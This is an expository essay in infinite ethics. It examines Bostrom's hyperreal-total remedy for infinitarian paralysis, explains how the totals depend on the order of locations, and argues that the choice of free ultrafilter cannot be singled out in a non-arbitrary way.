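# Hyperreal totals for infinite worlds and the objection that the ultrafilter is arbitrary

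## Infinitarian paralysis and Bostrom's hyperreal totals

Infinite ethics deals with worlds that contain infinitely many people, or infinitely much of anything else that matters morally. Its main difficulty arises for aggregative consequentialist theories, such as classical utilitarianism, which judge acts by their effect on the total value of the world, the sum of the values of its parts. In a finite world the sum is an ordinary number, and an act that helps somebody raises it. In an infinite world the sum may be infinite or may not exist, and then it is unclear whether helping somebody raises the total.

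In *Infinite Ethics*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this problem infinitarian paralysis and examined several possible repairs. One replaces the ordinary sum with a hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitesimal numbers, and they obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal makes it larger, so a small good deed can increase even an infinite total. However, some of the resulting verdicts depend on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that nobody can fully specify and that there is no ethical reason to choose.

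### The paralysis argument

In this literature, a location is any part of a world that carries value, such as a person, a day or a region of space. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed positive amount ε, infinitely many locations have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of −ε or less. Without the fixed amount, the local values could shrink quickly enough for their sum to converge, as 1 − 1 + ½ − ½ + ¼ − ¼ + … converges to zero, and there would be no puzzle.

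The argument then runs as follows.

1. In a canonically infinite world the good locations add up to an infinite amount of positive value, and the bad ones to an infinite amount of negative value.
2. Anything a human being can do adds or removes only a finite amount of either.
3. In cardinal arithmetic, the standard arithmetic of infinite sizes, adding a finite quantity to an infinite one, or subtracting it, leaves the infinite quantity unchanged.
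4. So every available act leaves the total good and the total bad where they were.
5. If acts are right or wrong by their effect on the total, no act is better than any other.

Ending a famine and causing one come out level. Bostrom treats this as a reductio that even hardened utilitarians should accept.

Subtracting the bad from the good makes matters worse, because the net value is undefined. If infinitely many locations are worth k and infinitely many are worth −k, the sum depends on how they are grouped. In (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + … each bracket is worth k, so the sum diverges to positive infinity, while in (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + … each bracket is worth −k, so it diverges to negative infinity. Neither separate totals of good and bad, which no act changes, nor a single net total, which does not exist, can therefore give an aggregative consequentialist any reason to prefer one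 act to another.

The argument does not require certainty that the universe is infinite. On standard decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a canonically infinite world has any probability above zero, its infinite value makes the expected amount of good infinite whatever the agent does. Bostrom thinks the probability is high. Cosmological data favour a flat or open universe, which on the simplest assumptions about its shape is spatially infinite. If each of infinitely many planets has some finite chance of producing intelligent life, then with probability one there are infinitely many people, infinitely many of them happy and infinitely many miserable. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, also cites inflationary cosmology, some versions of which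 generate endless "pocket universes".

Adopting a different view of what is valuable does not avoid the paralysis, because pleasure, satisfied preferences, virtue and democratic government would all occur infinitely often in such a universe. Average utilitarianism has the same problem, since a finite change does not alter an infinite average. Bostrom therefore examines the formal parts of the theory: the domain rule, which fixes which locations count; the aggregation rule, which combines their values; and the selection rule, which determines the choice of act from the values of worlds. The hyperreal proposal changes only the aggregation rule.

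### Why a ranking of worlds is not enough

Another approach is to rank infinite worlds against each other without assigning them totals. Economists and philosophers have worked on this for decades, and much of their work uses a few principles. Strong Pareto is the principle that one world is better than another if it is better at some location and worse at none. Finite Anonymity is the principle that swapping the values of finitely many locations does not change how good a world is. Anonymity is deliberately restricted to finitely many locations because, according to a survey by Pivato and Fleurbaey, the impossibility results in this area come mainly from the tension between Pareto and anonymity.

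Overtaking applies when the locations come in an order, like the days of an endless life. It compares worlds by their running totals, the sums of their first one, two, three and so on local values. One world ranks above another if its running total is higher from some position onward. Suppose one world has local values (2, 2, 2, 2, …) and another has (1, 3, 1, 1, …). Strong Pareto does not rank them, because the second world is better at the second location. Their running totals are (2, 4, 6, 8, …) and (1, 4, 5, 6, …). The first world's total is higher from the third position onward, so it is the better world under overtaking.

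Verdicts like this seem right as far as they go. Bostrom's complaint is that even a complete ranking would leave an agent stuck, because nobody chooses between worlds directly. People choose between acts, and an act comes with a spread of possible outcomes. Here is his illustration, with the worlds relabelled:

- X: 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, …
- Y: 1, 2, 7, 4, 5, 10, 7, 8, 13, …
- Z: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, …

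Suppose that X overtakes Y and Y overtakes Z. One act brings about Y for certain, while another brings about X with probability p and Z otherwise. The ranking of X, Y and Z doesn't determine how large p must be for the second act to be better. To work that out, the agent needs to know how much better X is than Y, and Y than Z, in a form that can be multiplied by a probability.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such quantities from preferences alone. If someone's preferences over gambles satisfy certain conditions, one can construct a numerical utility scale from them. Bostrom rejects this method here, I think because it would be circular. The construction starts from a ranking of gambles over worlds, and we lack such a ranking when the worlds are infinite.

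### Hyperreal numbers and free ultrafilters

Philosophers of religion already had a use for infinite values with enough structure for such sums. Pascal's wager is the argument that one should bet on God's existence because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs a finite stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* explains that in the standard form of the argument, ∞ + r = ∞ for every real number r, and ∞ × r = ∞ for every positive one. A 50% chance of heaven is then worth as much as heaven for certain. Sobel (1996), in *Pascalian wagers*, examined the problems with using such infinities to measure value and added an appendix on hyperreals. In a chapter on the same subject in his later book *Logic and Theism*, Sobel recommends hyperreals to decision theorists with the words "Let it be, for it works and is done."

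Bostrom quotes the remark but thinks it is true only of decision theory, which takes the values of outcomes as given and can use hyperreal values if someone supplies them. An aggregative ethicist must first explain which hyperreal value to assign to a given world.

That requires a look at how mathematicians build these numbers. Abraham Robinson developed the theory in the 1960s, and in the usual construction a hyperreal is something that an infinite sequence of real numbers represents. The real number 5 corresponds to (5, 5, 5, …). Addition and multiplication go position by position. The sequence (1, 2, 3, …) represents an infinite number, ω, and (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) represents its inverse, an infinitesimal, since multiplying the two position by position gives (1, 1, 1, …). (Bostrom's paper prints the inverse as (1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …), a slip: the product would then fall infinitesimally short of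 1.)

Different sequences can represent the same hyperreal, much as 1/3 and 9/27 are the same fraction. Two sequences do so when they agree at a "large" set of positions, and one hyperreal is greater than another when its sequence is greater at a large set of positions. A free ultrafilter is a consistent choice of which sets of positions count as large. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- no finite set is large;
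- of any set and its complement, exactly one is large;
- any set that contains a large set is itself large;
- the positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.

(Askell's summary has "subsets" in the third condition where it needs supersets. With subsets, even the empty set would be large.)

A set missing only finitely many positions is large, because its complement is finite. So if one sequence is greater than another from some point onward, it represents the greater number under every free ultrafilter. The conditions also guarantee that any two hyperreals can be compared. For any sequences a and b, the positions divide into those where a is greater, those where b is greater and those where they are equal. No two of these sets can both be large, because they share no positions and the empty set is not large. At least one must be large, because otherwise all three complements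 would be large, and no position belongs to all three complements. Exactly one set is therefore large, and it determines whether a > b, b > a or a = b. The proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without giving a rule that defines them.

Hyperreals are useful for ethics because they inherit the ordinary arithmetic of the reals. In particular, a + 1 is greater than a for every hyperreal a, including infinite ones. Step 3 of the paralysis argument is therefore false of hyperreals, although it is true of cardinal numbers.

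### From local values to running totals

Bostrom points out that infinitarian paralysis returns if we assign hyperreal values in the obvious way, by listing a world's local values in order and treating that sequence as the number. This method correctly ranks the world (2, 2, 2, …), worth 2, above the world (1, 1, 1, …), worth 1. But (1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 3, 1, 1, …) differ at only one position, so they agree on a large set of positions and are the same hyperreal. Raising the value of one person's life from 1 to 3 therefore leaves the value of the world unchanged. Human acts presumably alter only finitely many locations, so they wouldn't change the world's value either.

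Bostrom instead uses the sequence of running totals. The hyperreal total of a world with local values (v₁, v₂, v₃, …) is the hyperreal that (v₁, v₁ + v₂, v₁ + v₂ + v₃, …) represents. Bostrom credits the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord in a footnote. The following worlds are from Bostrom's paper.

| Local values | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
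| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 1, 3, 1, 1, … | 1, 4, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 1, 3, 1, … | 1, 2, 5, 6, … | ω + 2 |
| 1, 4, 1, 1, … | 1, 5, 6, 7, … | ω + 3 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 1, 4, 9, 16, … | ω² |

In the third row, the running totals are (1, 4, 5, 6, …). Adding 2 to every term of (1, 2, 3, 4, …) gives (3, 4, 5, 6, …). The two sequences differ only at the first position, so they represent the same number, ω + 2. Ignoring differences at finitely many positions made the first attempt fail, but it is harmless here because a change at one location changes every later total.

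The same reasoning applies to any world. If an act adds an amount c at the tenth location, every running total from the tenth onward rises by c. Those positions form a large set, so the hyperreal total also rises by exactly c. For example, the canonically infinite world (1, −1, 1, −1, …) has running totals (1, 0, 1, 0, …). If an act relieves the suffering at the second location, raising its value from −1 to 0, the totals become (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …), which are one higher everywhere after the first position. The gain is 1 whichever ultrafilter is used, even though the hyperreal number that the original totals represent depends on that choice.

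Hyperreal totals satisfy Strong Pareto, because an improvement at one location with no loss elsewhere raises every running total from that location on. They also satisfy Finite Anonymity, because swapping finitely many locations leaves the running totals unchanged once the sum has passed the last of them. This is why the third and fourth rows of the table agree. A world that overtakes another has the higher hyperreal total by the definition of "greater".

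### A gamble between infinite worlds

With totals in hand, choice under uncertainty becomes a calculation. Bostrom considers an act A that brings about (1, 3, 1, 1, …) for certain, and an act B that brings about (1, 1, 1, 1, …) with probability p and (1, 4, 1, 1, …) with probability 1 − p. From the table,

EV(A) = ω + 2

EV(B) = pω + (1 − p)(ω + 3) = ω + 3 − 3p

The infinite parts of B's expected value recombine into a single ω, because p and 1 − p add up to 1. Subtracting one line from the other,

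EV(B) − EV(A) = 1 − 3p

B is better exactly when p is below 1/3, and the acts tie at p = 1/3. In cardinal arithmetic all three worlds have the same infinite value, so neither act is better. A ranking of the worlds would place B's good outcome above A's outcome and B's bad outcome below it, but would not determine the threshold for p. The hyperreal answer matches what a utilitarian would say in a finite world when choosing between a sure benefit of 2 and a 1 − p chance of a benefit of 3. That seems to be the right result, and it is a good part of the method's appeal.

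Hyperreal totals also settle the earlier choice between Y for certain and a gamble on X or Z, though the answer is less comfortable. After n locations, X is ahead of Y by roughly 5n/3, whereas Y is ahead of Z by an amount that grows like n²/2. The possible loss is therefore infinitely larger than the possible gain, so any positive real probability of Z, however small, makes the gamble worse than the sure thing. This is a mild form of what Bostrom calls fanaticism, where slight chances of infinite stakes dominate a decision. Hyperreals neither create nor remove this problem.

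### Where the proposal stood

Ord (2025) writes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that he made his suggestion to Bostrom in 2004. The economist Marcus Pivato independently developed much the same method and published it first. Pivato (2008), in *Sustainable preferences via nondiscounted, hyperreal intergenerational welfare functions*, used hyperreals to evaluate endless streams of utility across generations, and obtained a complete ordering that satisfies Pareto and does not discount the future. The method suits this economic setting better than the ethical one because generations come in an order, which the inhabitants of an infinite universe lack.

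Bostrom judged the hyperreal approach "the most powerful one to date" among remedies that alter the aggregation rule alone. Principles such as overtaking only rank worlds, so they give no numbers to multiply by probabilities. The other candidate, value-density, does give such numbers, because it measures an infinite world by its average value per unit of space and time. But a world whose local values keep growing, like X or Y, has no such average, and where the average exists, no finite act changes it. For example, (1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 3, 1, 1, …) both average 1. Only the hyperreal totals reflect the extra 2 and can still be used in an expected-value calculation.

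## What the totals depend on: the order of locations and the ultrafilter

A hyperreal total depends on the local values, the order of the locations, and the free ultrafilter. It helps to consider the order and the ultrafilter separately, because many effects of the order are the same whichever free ultrafilter is chosen.

### Rearranging an infinite hotel

Bostrom imagines a hotel with infinitely many numbered rooms, each with one guest whose well-being is either 1 or 0. In one world two out of every three guests have a well-being of 1, and in the other only one in three does.

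| World | Well-being, room by room | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, … |
| One-third | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, … |

The two-thirds hotel's running total is higher from the second room onward, and the gap grows without limit, so its hyperreal total is infinitely higher under every free ultrafilter. Yet both hotels have infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many at zero, so the guests of the one-third hotel could swap rooms until it looked exactly like the other, without anyone arriving, leaving or changing in well-being. Ranking the two-thirds hotel higher is still consistent with Finite Anonymity, because the swap involves infinitely many guests.

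Bostrom uses the hotel to object to a rival rule that ranks worlds by comparing ever larger regions, and writes that the hyperreal approach has the same problem "as soon as we fix on a specific ultrafilter". But the approach has this problem even before we choose one, because every ultrafilter gives the same result for the hotel.

The verdict is awkward for a classical utilitarian, who holds that everyone counts equally wherever they live. Bostrom grants that some aggregative theories could accept it. They could still give no person a special status and add up value in the usual way in finite worlds.

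There is also a reason to expect some cost of this kind. Ord cites the economist Luc Lauwers, who showed in 1998 that no theory can combine Pareto with indifference to all infinite rearrangements. A pair of worlds that Askell takes from Luc Van Liedekerke is enough to see why:

- (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)

The lower world is better at the second location and no worse anywhere else, so it is better by Strong Pareto. But it is also a rearrangement of the upper world, obtained by moving the 1s at positions 3, 5, 7, … to positions 2, 3, 5, … and every 0 two places later. On a theory where rearrangement never affects a world's value, the two worlds would be equally good.

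Ord gives a similar defence of a result that looks absurd at first. Adding an uneventful day, worth 0, to the start of the stream (1, 2, 3, …) lowers the hyperreal total by ω. But the new stream (0, 1, 2, 3, …) is the old one with every day made worse by 1, so Pareto requires ranking it lower.

These arguments show that anyone who accepts Pareto must let some infinite rearrangements matter, but they don't show that the order of rooms or days is the right one to use.

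### Finding a centre in space

Days come one after another, but some worlds have no first day or extend in several dimensions. For these worlds, Bostrom proposes an expanding sphere centred on the agent making the decision. The first running total is the value inside a sphere of some volume v, the second is the value inside a sphere of volume 2v, and so on. The sphere eventually includes every location at a finite distance from the agent.

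The total can depend on where the region is centred. One example is an endless row of locations with the values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, where the region grows by one location on each side at every step.

| Centre | Running totals | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| the location worth −1 | −1, −3, −5, −7, … | −2ω + 1 |
| the location worth 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| the location worth 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 2ω − 1 |

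Bostrom makes this row one part of a larger world and places the agent in a separate part, infinitely far away in the ordering. No location in the row is then the natural centre, so the row's value is undefined. Putting the agent inside the row would give the row a value, but then two agents a few steps apart would disagree about whether their common world was infinitely bad or infinitely good. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a world has one total value, which everybody ought to promote.

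Ord concedes that his own version, which sweeps an expanding surface through space, needs a privileged origin, and physical space is widely thought to lack one. Relativity adds further difficulties, and Ord thinks his theory needs substantial development before it could apply to a realistic universe.

### Places against persons

Hyperreal totals satisfy Strong Pareto for whatever locations are listed. If these are places and times, the totals can still conflict with Pareto for persons. Askell discusses a case by the philosopher James Cain in which infinitely many immortal people are spread through space. A sphere one foot across appears and widens by a foot every year. Everyone outside it is happy, and everyone inside it suffers. At any moment only finitely many people are suffering, while infinitely many are happy. But the sphere eventually reaches each person, so each is happy for a finite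 time and then suffers for ever. In the opposite world, where people are happy inside the sphere and suffer outside it, every person has a better life than in the first.

We can apply hyperreal totals to a simplified version of this case, with the people in a single row. Suppose the suffering reaches person k after k years, and count each happy year as 1 and each year of suffering as −1. The method needs a sequence of growing regions of space and time, and the answer depends on how fast the regions widen.

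- If region n covers the first n years and the first 2n people, its value is n² + n, and the total is ω² + ω.
- If region n covers the first 2n years and the first n people, its value is n − n², and the total is ω − ω².

In the opposite world all the signs are reversed. With the wide regions, the spreading suffering is therefore infinitely better than the spreading happiness, although it is worse for everybody. Again the ultrafilter makes no difference. Askell points out that a rule requiring all uniform expansions to agree gives no verdict on Cain's case. Comparing hyperreal totals always gives a verdict, because each total comes from one particular sequence of regions.

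The conflict can arise without immortal people. In another of Askell's examples, the same people inhabit infinitely many islands in two possible worlds, four to an island. In Balmy, three people on each island are happy and one is miserable. In Blustery, one is happy and three are miserable. If happy lives are worth 1 and miserable ones −1, adding up island by island gives a total of 2ω for Balmy and −2ω for Blustery. But Askell places people on different islands in the two worlds so that everyone who is happy in Balmy is also happy in Blustery, as are infinitely many people who are miserable in Balmy. Blustery is therefore better for infinitely many people and worse for none. Askell concludes that ethical comparisons should depend on how the people fare and not on the pattern of well-being across space.

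Listing the people instead of the islands would make the totals respect Pareto for persons, but people have no natural order. Askell finds it implausible that something like order of birth should matter morally. Ord does not see how to apply the hyperreal method to an unordered set of persons, and he restricts it to value spread through space.

### When the ultrafilter matters

Even with the order fixed, some totals depend on the ultrafilter. Bostrom compares a world in which every location is worth 0 with the world (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …), whose running totals repeat the pattern 1, −1, 0. They are 1 at positions 1, 4, 7, …, −1 at positions 2, 5, 8, …, and 0 at positions 3, 6, 9, …. Exactly one of these three sets of positions is large, and the ultrafilter determines which. The second world is therefore better than the first by exactly 1, worse by exactly 1, or equally good.

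Changing how the world is divided into locations has much the same effect. If each location lasts three days instead of one, its value is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the world ties with the empty one under every ultrafilter. If the first location is a single day and the rest are three days each, the running totals are 1, 1, 1, …, and the world comes out better than the empty one. Askell credits a related observation to the philosopher Frank Arntzenius: if successive seconds are worth 1, 3, 1, 3, …, the running totals are 4, 8, 12, … when each location lasts two seconds and 5, 12, 17, … when each lasts three.

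The choice of ultrafilter can change more than a difference of 1: it can determine whether a world is infinitely good or infinitely bad. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, gives an example with running totals 1, −2, 3, −4, 5, −6, …, so the local values are 1, −3, 5, −7, 9, −11, …. If the odd positions form a large set, the sequence of totals represents the same hyperreal as (1, 2, 3, 4, …), which Arntzenius calls α and Bostrom calls ω. If the even positions form a large set, it represents −α.

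A comparison between two worlds' hyperreal totals, such as "the first is higher", holds under every free ultrafilter exactly when it holds between their running totals at all but finitely many positions.

If the comparison fails at only finitely many positions, it holds under every free ultrafilter, because a set that lacks only finitely many positions is always large. If it fails at infinitely many positions, d₁, d₂, d₃, …, then it fails under some free ultrafilter. We can construct one from any free ultrafilter by calling a set of positions large in the new sense if the numbers k for which dₖ belongs to it form a large set in the old sense. The new ultrafilter satisfies the four conditions because the old one does. The positions where the comparison fails include dₖ for every k, so they form a large set in the new sense, and the comparison fails under the new ultrafilter.

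It follows, as Ord notes, that one world has the higher total under every ultrafilter exactly when it overtakes the other. The test also covers whether one world is at least as good as another. Askell discusses the worlds (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 1, …), whose running totals differ by 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The first is at least as good under every ultrafilter, but it is strictly better only if the odd positions form a large set.

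### Finite changes and endless ones

The test limits how much the choice of ultrafilter matters. An act that changes finitely many locations by a net amount d changes the hyperreal total by exactly d under every ultrafilter. In Ord's example, the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2, depending on the ultrafilter, but adding 7 to one of its terms raises the total by 7 either way. The order of the locations and the centre of the sphere don't affect this change either, since any list or expanding region eventually includes all the changed locations.

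This carries over to decisions under uncertainty. If an agent doesn't know which of several infinite worlds is actual, and the available acts make only finite changes to each without altering their probabilities, the infinite totals cancel when the agent compares expected values. So under the assumption in the paralysis argument that human beings can make only finite changes, hyperreal totals remove the paralysis whichever ultrafilter one uses.

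The assumption may be false, though. Suppose that rescuing someone adds 1 to the value of the first location but also disturbs everything that comes later, so that different people meet and different children are born. Suppose also that each later location is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of the others and of what would have happened without the rescue. The running difference between the two worlds' totals starts at 1. At each later step it rises by 1 with probability 1/4, falls by 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same. With probability one, such a random walk visits every integer infinitely often. So there is an ultrafilter under which the rescue made the world better by 1, another under which it made the world worse by 1,000, and others under which it made the world infinitely better or infinitely worse.

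The rescue still looks right in advance, because the expected value of each later location is 1/2 whatever the agent does. But Bostrom's method gives each possible world a total before multiplying by probabilities. Here there are infinitely many possible futures, and one limitation Ord lists is that the theory does not directly provide a way to sum or integrate hyperreal values. Taking expectations at each location before adding would avoid this difficulty, and Arntzenius's proposal starts from expected values.

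Whether real acts have endless effects is partly a question for physics. Bostrom notes that, on current cosmology, the region we can influence probably contains finitely many locations of value, but thinks a reasonable agent must give some probability to its containing infinitely many. Askell says that if eternal inflation is correct, the region may contain infinitely many people, and that this would strengthen James Lenman's "cluelessness" objection that consequentialists cannot know whether their acts do more good than harm in the long run. I would treat the random future only as a warning, since real effects needn't resemble independent coin tosses, but it shows that the dependence is not confined to artificial sequences.

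### Why an arbitrary choice matters more in ethics

Mathematicians make the same arbitrary choice of ultrafilter without harm. They mostly use hyperreals to prove theorems about ordinary numbers and, as Ord explains, they round off the results at the end, so their conclusions don't depend on the choice. But an aggregative ethicist keeps the hyperreal itself as the value of the world. Bostrom thinks such arbitrariness is undesirable in the foundations of a theory of value. Arntzenius says of the odd and even positions that "there clearly is no unique correct choice here", and Askell calls the result unacceptable.

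Bostrom considers two replies. The first is that the indeterminacy is a virtue, because our intuitions about (1, −2, 1, …) and the empty world are also indeterminate. This has some force, but it is a reason not to pick an ultrafilter, since each one gives a definite answer. The second is that further constraints will single out one ultrafilter. Bostrom objects that even then, rearranging infinitely many values could change a world's total.

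The sign of an infinite total can also affect choices with ordinary stakes. Suppose an act brings a guaranteed benefit of 1 but adds a one-in-a-billion chance of getting Arntzenius's world instead of an empty one. The act's advantage is 1 + ω/10⁹ or 1 − ω/10⁹, depending on the ultrafilter. The infinite term outweighs the benefit in both cases, so the ultrafilter alone determines whether the act is right.

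### Bostrom's remaining costs

The first two costs on Bostrom's final list are that the pattern of value matters morally and that the ultrafilter is arbitrary. Several others concern the rest of the theory. The hyperreal method cannot evaluate every world, such as one where a single location has infinite value. Bostrom's simplest remedy is to ignore such worlds when making decisions, which risks distorting the decisions. For example, a research council that ignores all infinite worlds might reject the stronger of two physics proposals because the theory under study implies an infinite universe. An optional addition is to evaluate an agent's choice together with the choices of all the agent's copies elsewhere in the universe, but this may take the theory further from its original spirit.

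The hyperreal approach also faces the problem of fanaticism, because it gives infinite values absolute priority. In Bostrom's example, it would recommend an act that raises the probability of an infinite good by far less than a trillionth of one per cent and destroys a million human species. Its defenders might hope that far-fetched possibilities on either side cancel out, but Bostrom replies that they would have to cancel exactly. Ord accepts that hyperreal totals are fanatical in this sense, but doubts that treating infinity differently would solve the problem, because very large finite stakes cause similar trouble.

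Bostrom thinks a defender of the theory can avoid fanaticism and distortion in practice only by assuming that we are unlikely to meet the situations that produce them. This empirical assumption is false in some possible worlds, so the theory cannot meet the strictest standard, which requires an ethical theory to give acceptable advice in every possible case.

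## Whether one ultrafilter can be singled out

In his second reply to the charge of arbitrariness, Bostrom promised that further constraints would select one ultrafilter. Other replies are attempts to show that the choice is harmless, or to eliminate it by averaging over ultrafilters. Set theory limits what any of these replies can achieve.

### What "non-constructible" means

Most mathematics rests on the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory together with the axiom of choice. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms alone are not enough to prove that there is a free ultrafilter on the natural numbers. They are still not enough with dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom of choice that permits an endless sequence of choices, each depending on the one before. With the full axiom of choice, there are 2^(2^ℵ₀) free ultrafilters on the natural numbers, where ℵ₀ is the number of natural numbers, which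 is as many as there are collections of sets of natural numbers.

Coin tosses show why free ultrafilters are hard to single out. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each position and ask how probable it is that the positions showing heads form a large set. Changing finitely many tosses never changes whether that set is large, so if this event had a probability, Kolmogorov's zero–one law would make it 0 or 1. But turning over every coin swaps the heads with the tails, and exactly one of the two sets is large, so the probability would also have to be 1/2. The event therefore has no probability. It is a non-measurable set, which means that the standard theory of probability and length cannot assign it a size.

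Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, explains the relevance of two results by the logician Robert Solovay. Solovay described a universe of sets in which the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice hold and every set of real numbers is measurable, so it contains no free ultrafilter. In a second universe, the full axiom of choice holds but every set of reals that a formula can define is measurable, so free ultrafilters exist but no formula defines one. Therefore, nobody can prove from the standard axioms that a particular formula defines a free ultrafilter.

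This limit applies to proofs from the standard axioms, and stronger axioms can remove it. Kurt Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which admits only sets built up in definite stages, provides a definable order of all sets. One could then pick the first free ultrafilter in that order, but its position would not be an ethical reason to use it.

### Choosing an infinite position

A hyperreal system extends sequences as well as numbers. If S(n) is a world's running total at position n, the extension gives a running total S(N) at every infinite whole number N. When the sequence (n₁, n₂, n₃, …) represents N, the sequence (S(n₁), S(n₂), S(n₃), …) represents S(N). Since (1, 2, 3, …) represents ω, the hyperreal total of a world is S(ω), its running total at position ω.

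Conversely, each infinite position N defines a free ultrafilter, in which a set of positions counts as large if its extension contains N. Ranking worlds by their hyperreal totals under this ultrafilter gives the same result as ranking them by S(N). Choosing an ultrafilter therefore amounts to choosing an infinite position at which to read the running totals.

Ord notes that whether ω is even or odd depends on the ultrafilter. The value of some worlds therefore depends on it too. Arntzenius's world, with running totals 1, −2, 3, −4, …, is infinitely good if ω is odd and infinitely bad if ω is even. Bostrom's world, with values 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …, is better than, worse than or equal to the empty world depending on the remainder when ω is divided by 3.

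There is no smallest infinite position, because if N is infinite then so is N − 1. N − 1 also has the opposite parity, so stopping one step earlier reverses the sign of the total for Arntzenius's world.

Ord lists "Why ω?" among the open problems for the theory and suggests that we might pick an infinite unit by fiat, as people could have picked any platinum rod to be the metre. The comparison works for worlds like (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …), where the second is worth twice the first at every position. It fails for the disputed cases, because moving from ω to ω − 1 can change which of two worlds is better. Choosing a longer standard rod changes all measured lengths by the same factor, so it never changes which of two objects is longer.

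Ord also suggests using the surreal numbers, a different system of infinite numbers, in which ω stands out as the simplest number above 1, 2, 3 and so on. But the method also needs a rule that extends every sequence of running totals to position ω. If the rule preserves ordinary logic, the sets whose extensions contain ω form a free ultrafilter, so choosing the rule still involves choosing an ultrafilter.

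### Isomorphic fields and a definable field

One technical reply, which Ord points out, is that if the continuum hypothesis is true, the hyperreals are the same up to isomorphism whichever ultrafilter is used. The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the reals. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two systems that preserves addition, multiplication and order.

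An isomorphism between two systems need not match a world's total in one with its total in the other, and sometimes it cannot. Any isomorphism matches 0 with 0 and positive numbers with positive numbers. Arntzenius's world has a positive total in a system where ω is odd and a negative total in one where ω is even, so no isomorphism matches those two totals. Without assuming the continuum hypothesis, we can construct two such systems that are isomorphic. Swapping positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns an ultrafilter in which the set of odd positions is large into one in which the set of even positions is large. The two ultrafilters give isomorphic number systems, but the world's total is positive in the first and negative in the second.

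A second reply appeals to a theorem that Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah published in 2004. They defined a hyperreal field, roughly by combining all the ultrafilters in one construction instead of choosing among them. This answers the objection that no hyperreal field can be defined. But to value a world in this field, we still have to choose an infinite position. The sets whose extensions contain that position form a free ultrafilter, so defining the position would also define a free ultrafilter. The standard axioms cannot prove that any formula defines a free ultrafilter, so they cannot prove that any formula picks out an infinite position in the Kanovei–Shelah field.

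### Selecting by density or divisibility

The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's promise, because a list of constraints that provably left exactly one ultrafilter would define it. No explicit list can provably do this under the standard axioms. Constraints might still settle the cases people care about. For example, Bostrom supposes an ultrafilter that agrees with value-density wherever value-density gives a result.

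For worlds whose locations form a sequence, density is the limit of S(n)/n, the average value per location, where S(n) is the running total after n locations. Suppose two worlds have densities a and b, with a greater than b. The difference between their running totals, divided by n, approaches a − b, so from some position onward the first world has the larger running total. It therefore has the higher hyperreal total under every free ultrafilter, and the constraint rules none of them out.

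If two worlds have equal densities, value-density ranks them as equally good, and the hyperreal ranking cannot always agree. For example, the world (1, 0, 0, 0, …) has density zero, like the empty world, but its hyperreal total is 1 under every ultrafilter, and Strong Pareto requires it to be better than the empty world. Bostrom's constraint is therefore impossible to satisfy if it covers ties, and every ultrafilter satisfies it if it does not.

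A more promising constraint is that for every positive whole number t, the multiples t, 2t, 3t, … form a large set. In other words, ω is divisible by every ordinary positive whole number. The constraint is consistent because any finite collection of these sets has infinitely many positions in common. Numerosity theory, which measures infinite sets so that a part is always smaller than the whole, uses requirements of this kind.

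An ultrafilter that contains the set of multiples of k, for every positive integer k, settles the total of every world whose local values repeat in a cycle. If the cycle has length k and sum s, the running total after m cycles is ms, so the hyperreal total is sω/k. Bostrom's (1, −2, 1, …) therefore has a total of exactly 0. Such an ultrafilter also makes the totals more impartial. Lauwers (2009) shows in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* that a world's value does not change when locations are rearranged only within successive blocks of some fixed length. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) are equally good, although their running totals differ at every odd position.

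However, the constraint always takes the total at the end of a cycle, and it is hard to see an ethical reason for that. The world (1, −1, 1, −1, …) is worth 0. Adding one neutral day at the start changes the running totals to 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the delayed world is worth 1. We could just as consistently require ω − 1 to be divisible by every whole number, which would change Arntzenius's world from infinitely bad to infinitely good.

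Many ultrafilters also remain. Given any free ultrafilter U, we can define a new one by counting a set of positions as large if the numbers k for which it contains k! form a large set under U. The new ultrafilter satisfies the constraint because k! is a multiple of t whenever k is at least t. Different choices of U give different new ultrafilters, so as many remain as there were at the beginning. If a world's running total is 1 at positions 2!, 4!, 6!, … and −1 everywhere else, some of the remaining ultrafilters make its total 1 and others make it −1.

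### Deriving the total from ethical axioms

Some attractive ethical principles, like arithmetic constraints, don't single out an ultrafilter. Pivato's 2008 hyperreal welfare function is linear and increasing, and neither the present nor the distant future dictates its ranking. But hyperreal totals are linear and increasing under every free ultrafilter, so requiring these properties doesn't favour any particular ultrafilter.

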